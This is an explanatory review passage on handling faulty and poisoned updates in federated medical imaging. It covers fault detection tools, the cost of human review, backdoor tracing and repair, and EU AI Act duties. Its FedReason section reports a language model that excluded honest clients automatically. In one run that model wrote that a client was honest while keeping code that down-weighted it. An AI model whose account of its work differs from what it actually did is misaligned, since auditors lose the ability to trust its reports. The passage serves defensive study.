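*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest medical federations, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Each site held out a fifth of its cases to score the shared model, and the organisers inspected the scores by hand.

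Data faults that clearly lowered the overall score showed up during training, and the team could correct them. The organisers found subtler faults only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. At one of these, Site 48, a small sample of shared scans contained wrongly drawn tumour outlines. Only about nine of the site's 46 cases were used for scoring. If their outlines were also wrong, a low score there doesn't show that the model was wrong.

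Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to such faults because the overall score kept rising. Site 48 is weak evidence for this because it held less than 1% of the cases, and they suggest that its small size limited the damage. A hospital with 5% of the weight could do more harm. The researchers don't know how much better the model would have been without the faulty data. They recommend automatic alerts when a site's score is low, and people would then look at the cases behind the score.

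Clear instructions may prevent more faults than review can find. The organisers gave every site written rules for outlining tumours, examples of common errors and software for preparing the scans. In a later survey, 96% of the sites said the data-preparation documentation was essential.

A filter that flags outliers would miss a mistake that most hospitals share. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a competition on the same task, in which one organiser looked through 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), with a median of five per institution. In 43 cases, someone had marked blood as tumour.

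Checking images by eye takes less time with the right software. In *An efficient magnetic resonance image data quality screening dashboard*, one reader used the dashboard to review 1,665 brain-scan studies at about 100 an hour. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been about ten an hour with ordinary viewing software. At those rates, the children's hospital would need about six hours to check its 600 new images with the dashboard and about 60 hours with ordinary software.

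Looking at the images doesn't always settle the question, however. Anyone can see that an X-ray has black and white swapped, but two radiologists may honestly disagree about a faint shadow on a lung, and a third opinion may not show which hospital has the wrong labels. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* reports low agreement among the people who rated the quality of tumour outlines on scans taken soon after surgery, which are especially hard to read.

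### Tools for finding the cause

A hospital's staff can narrow the search before they open any images. *HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method in which the hospital trains a second model on its own data alone and runs both models on the same images. The software groups the images on which the models disagree, and staff look through the groups.

In one case study, two clients had pictures of people with and without face masks. After 90 rounds, the two models gave different predictions for 547 of one client's pictures. One group of seven showed a person holding a banana over their mouth, which was wrongly labelled as a mask in the client's data. Other groups showed real masks with unusual patterns, which the shared model had not yet learned to recognise.

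By round 200, the models disagreed on only 347 pictures. The shared model recognised most of the patterned masks, but it also classified a banana as a mask. Disagreement can therefore shrink because the model has learned a rare but valid case, or because it has learned the client's mistake. Staff should compare the models early and keep a list of the suspicious images.

The evidence that this helps people is limited. Wang and colleagues set up three case studies themselves and interviewed three federated learning researchers for about an hour each. The interviewees found the tool useful, but they were not hospital staff trying to find a real fault.

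Other tools are for the server's operator. *VADAF* (Meng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) flags unusual clients and lets an expert look through their training history, but it needs unencrypted updates. The newer *FedCare* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also assesses how much each client contributes. Its evidence consists of two case studies, an experiment and an expert interview. A more convincing trial would compare reviewers' decisions on a mix of honest and harmful updates, with and without the tool.

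*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) adapts the debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and examine it step by step. Pausing a federation would leave every client waiting, so the server records each round and the developer works on a copy while training continues. Recording took about 1.2% of the training time.

To find a faulty client, the software runs the clients' models on random images and records which neurons become active. It leaves out one client at a time and looks for the group whose active neurons overlap most. It then flags the client missing from that group as possibly faulty. This requires no real images or labels.

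When all of one client's labels were wrong, the method identified that client every time in 36 settings. When 40% of the labels were wrong, it succeeded in about 58% of tests with one type of network and 87.5% with another. Partial mislabeling also does less harm. With 60% of one client's labels wrong, the shared model's accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 71.1%.

The basic procedure always flags a client as suspect, even if every client is honest, and the tests did not cover clients with systematically different kinds of data, such as the children's hospital. A flag is a good reason to start asking questions, but it isn't enough to justify excluding a member.

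### When human review is worth the time

Nobody can judge an update by reading its parameters. Gill and colleagues write that a model's parameters give a developer no meaningful information about a fault, and a person reading one parameter per second would need more than eleven days to read a million. Reviewers have to rely on scores, tests and what the client tells them.

The filter in the earlier example checked 10,000 updates and flagged about 209, of which only nine or ten were harmful. If those flags came in one day and each took 20 minutes to review, the work would take about 70 hours, or a full day for almost nine people. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, they would spend more than seven hours for every harmful update they confirmed, which is a poor use of time when the clients are phones.

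Twenty hospitals take 500 rounds to send 10,000 updates. Seventy hours of review is manageable when spread over months of training, and waiting for three flags in a row would reduce the hours further. But an attacker could avoid that rule by sending an honest update after every two harmful ones, so three flags within a block of ten rounds would be a better trigger. With twenty honest hospitals and independent flags at a rate of 2%, chance alone would set it off only about once in 500 rounds.

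Reviewers may also defer to the filter. A reviewer who confirmed all 209 flags would exclude the same 200 honest updates as a filter acting alone. Reviewers can just as easily learn to dismiss every flag. They would then be right over 95% of the time but would let in every harmful update the filter had caught, so the percentage of correct decisions is a bad measure of a reviewer.

The operator can test reviewers by adding prepared harmful and honest updates to the ones they review, then counting how many harmful updates they accept and how many honest ones they reject. Reviewers could also record a judgement based on the other evidence before they see the filter's score. This takes little effort and shows whether they ever disagree with the filter.

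Human review is most useful when it brings in new facts. At the children's hospital, a person settled the question by opening images that the server could not access. A second person looking at the same score would have added very little.

### Giving the job to a language model

A language model can examine updates much faster than a person can. *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, for this. Every ten rounds, the model ran code on the server to analyse the clients' updates and could test a few combined models on 500 labelled images. It then wrote a short program that combined the updates until the next call. The program could exclude clients, and no person had to approve it.

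In a simple attack, three of ten clients reversed their updates and made them three times as long. The system excluded all three from the first round onward and excluded no honest clients. The shared model reached 85.2% accuracy on small photographs, compared with 10.0% for plain averaging and 86.0% for FLTrust. Attackers who trained on wrong labels were harder to find. The system did not permanently exclude all of them until round 11 in one run and round 21 in another.

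Its worst mistake came in a run without attackers, in which clients trained models of three different sizes. Two honest clients had no pictures of one class, so their training made the model less likely to predict that class. The language model misclassified this as poisoning, and its programs excluded both clients in 36 of 40 rounds.

The server tested only the largest model, while the two clients had been training the middle-sized one. Accuracy on the missing class rose on the server's test images, which seemed to support the decision. But the middle-sized model's accuracy was about 53% in the measured rounds without the two clients, and 58% and 63% in two rounds with them.

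In another run, the language model correctly wrote in its notes that a client was honest but kept a rule that reduced the client's weight. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues advise auditors to read the code that ran as well as the explanation. They also recommend treating an exclusion as a hypothesis that needs other evidence, although their system applied exclusions automatically.

A run of 60 rounds cost $0.79 on average, and each call to the language model took about 41 seconds. At that price, the model could prepare every case for the reviewers by collecting the score history, running the tests and drafting questions for the hospital. People should still decide whether to exclude a member. The experiment did not include attackers who knew how the system worked, or anyone at the clients who could answer a question. The system also sends statistics about each client to the company that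 runs the language model, and these can reveal which diagnoses are common at a hospital.

*FedAgentBench* (2025) tests 24 language-model agents on selecting clients, cleaning data, matching labels and running the training in six healthcare settings, but not on deciding what to do about a suspicious update.

### What to do after a miss

Suppose the hospitals have released their classifier after 500 rounds, and a radiologist notices that it reports healthy lungs whenever a certain mark appears in the corner of an X-ray. The filter has missed a backdoor. The operator can respond in four steps:

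1. Stop the training and tell every hospital to stop using the model. They can go back to an earlier approved version or read the X-rays without one.
2. Find a clean saved model. The mark is now known, so the operator can add it to test images and try saved models from different rounds. By halving the range each time, it takes about nine tests to find where the backdoor first appears among 500 models.
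3. Trace the source. The server can recombine the updates from the rounds around that point, leaving out one hospital at a time, and see whose removal weakens the backdoor.
4. Repair the model by retraining it or by removing the source's influence.

The search in the second step works only if the backdoor stays in the model once it appears. A slow attack may have begun many rounds before anyone could measure it, so the operator should go back further than the first bad model.

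The operator needs records for the third step. Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that a response to poisoning depends on evidence of who acted, what changed and when, and on whether others can verify that evidence. With secure aggregation, the server may have no individual updates to examine. Even with full records, tracing an update to a hospital doesn't show whether a member of staff, an intruder or faulty software produced it.

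Retraining is the most reliable repair. FedDebug includes a function that returns to the round where the problem began, removes the faulty client and trains again from there. If the twenty hospitals return from round 500 to round 300, nineteen of them must repeat 200 rounds. By default, FedDebug also bars the faulty client from future rounds, but the developer can choose to readmit it.

Subtracting the bad hospital's old updates would be quicker, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and in each round the honest hospitals move it halfway to the correct value of 1. Without an attack, it reaches 0.5 and then 0.75. Now suppose the bad hospital adds 0.2 in each round:

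| | Honest change | Bad change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Round 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Subtracting the two bad changes leaves 0.65 instead of 0.75. The honest hospitals made a smaller change in round 2 because the first bad update had already moved the parameter closer to 1.

FedRecover, the repair method whose original test Khan and colleagues criticised, allows for this. The server keeps all the old models and updates, then repeats the training without the attackers. It estimates most of the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones and requests exact updates only in some rounds. This saves the hospitals work but introduces some error.

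Federated unlearning methods remove a client's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Hospitals may also need them when one leaves the federation and wants the influence of its data removed. After using such a method to repair a model, the operator should test again for the known backdoor. If the test finds nothing, that backdoor is probably gone, but the hospital that planted it may have planted another with a different trigger.

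Keeping every update from twenty hospitals over 500 rounds takes 4 TB if each update is 400 MB, or about 100 million parameters. Saving only the shared model after each round takes 200 GB and makes it possible to go back to an earlier model, but not to trace a harmful update or use FedRecover. For a model with a million parameters, all the updates would take only 40 GB, so there is little reason to delete them early to save space.

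Privacy is a better reason to delete stored updates, because they can reveal patients' data. The hospitals could keep the updates until a released model has been in use for an agreed time, and then delete them. They should choose that time knowing that a backdoor found after the deletion will be much harder to trace.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets duties on human oversight and poisoning for systems it classes as high-risk. A pneumonia classifier would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, but a phone keyboard would not.

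Article 14 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The article covers the doctors who use the finished classifier, but it doesn't directly require a human reviewer for client updates during training.

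Article 15 is more relevant to filtering. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The Act uses "model poisoning" for the second kind of attack, but in federated learning the term means altering a client's update. Altering an update may still fall under the article's general duty to resist outsiders who try to change how a system performs, though it is less clear whether a member hospital counts as an outsider. The article doesn't prescribe a filter or set a maximum error rate for one.

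Neither duty applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Act also exempts systems built only for scientific research, and most development work before a system reaches the market. The twenty hospitals could therefore train and test their classifier before these duties applied. Before they use it on patients, they need to agree which organisation is the provider. That organisation will need access to the filter's test results and the records of exclusions, even if another member runs the server.
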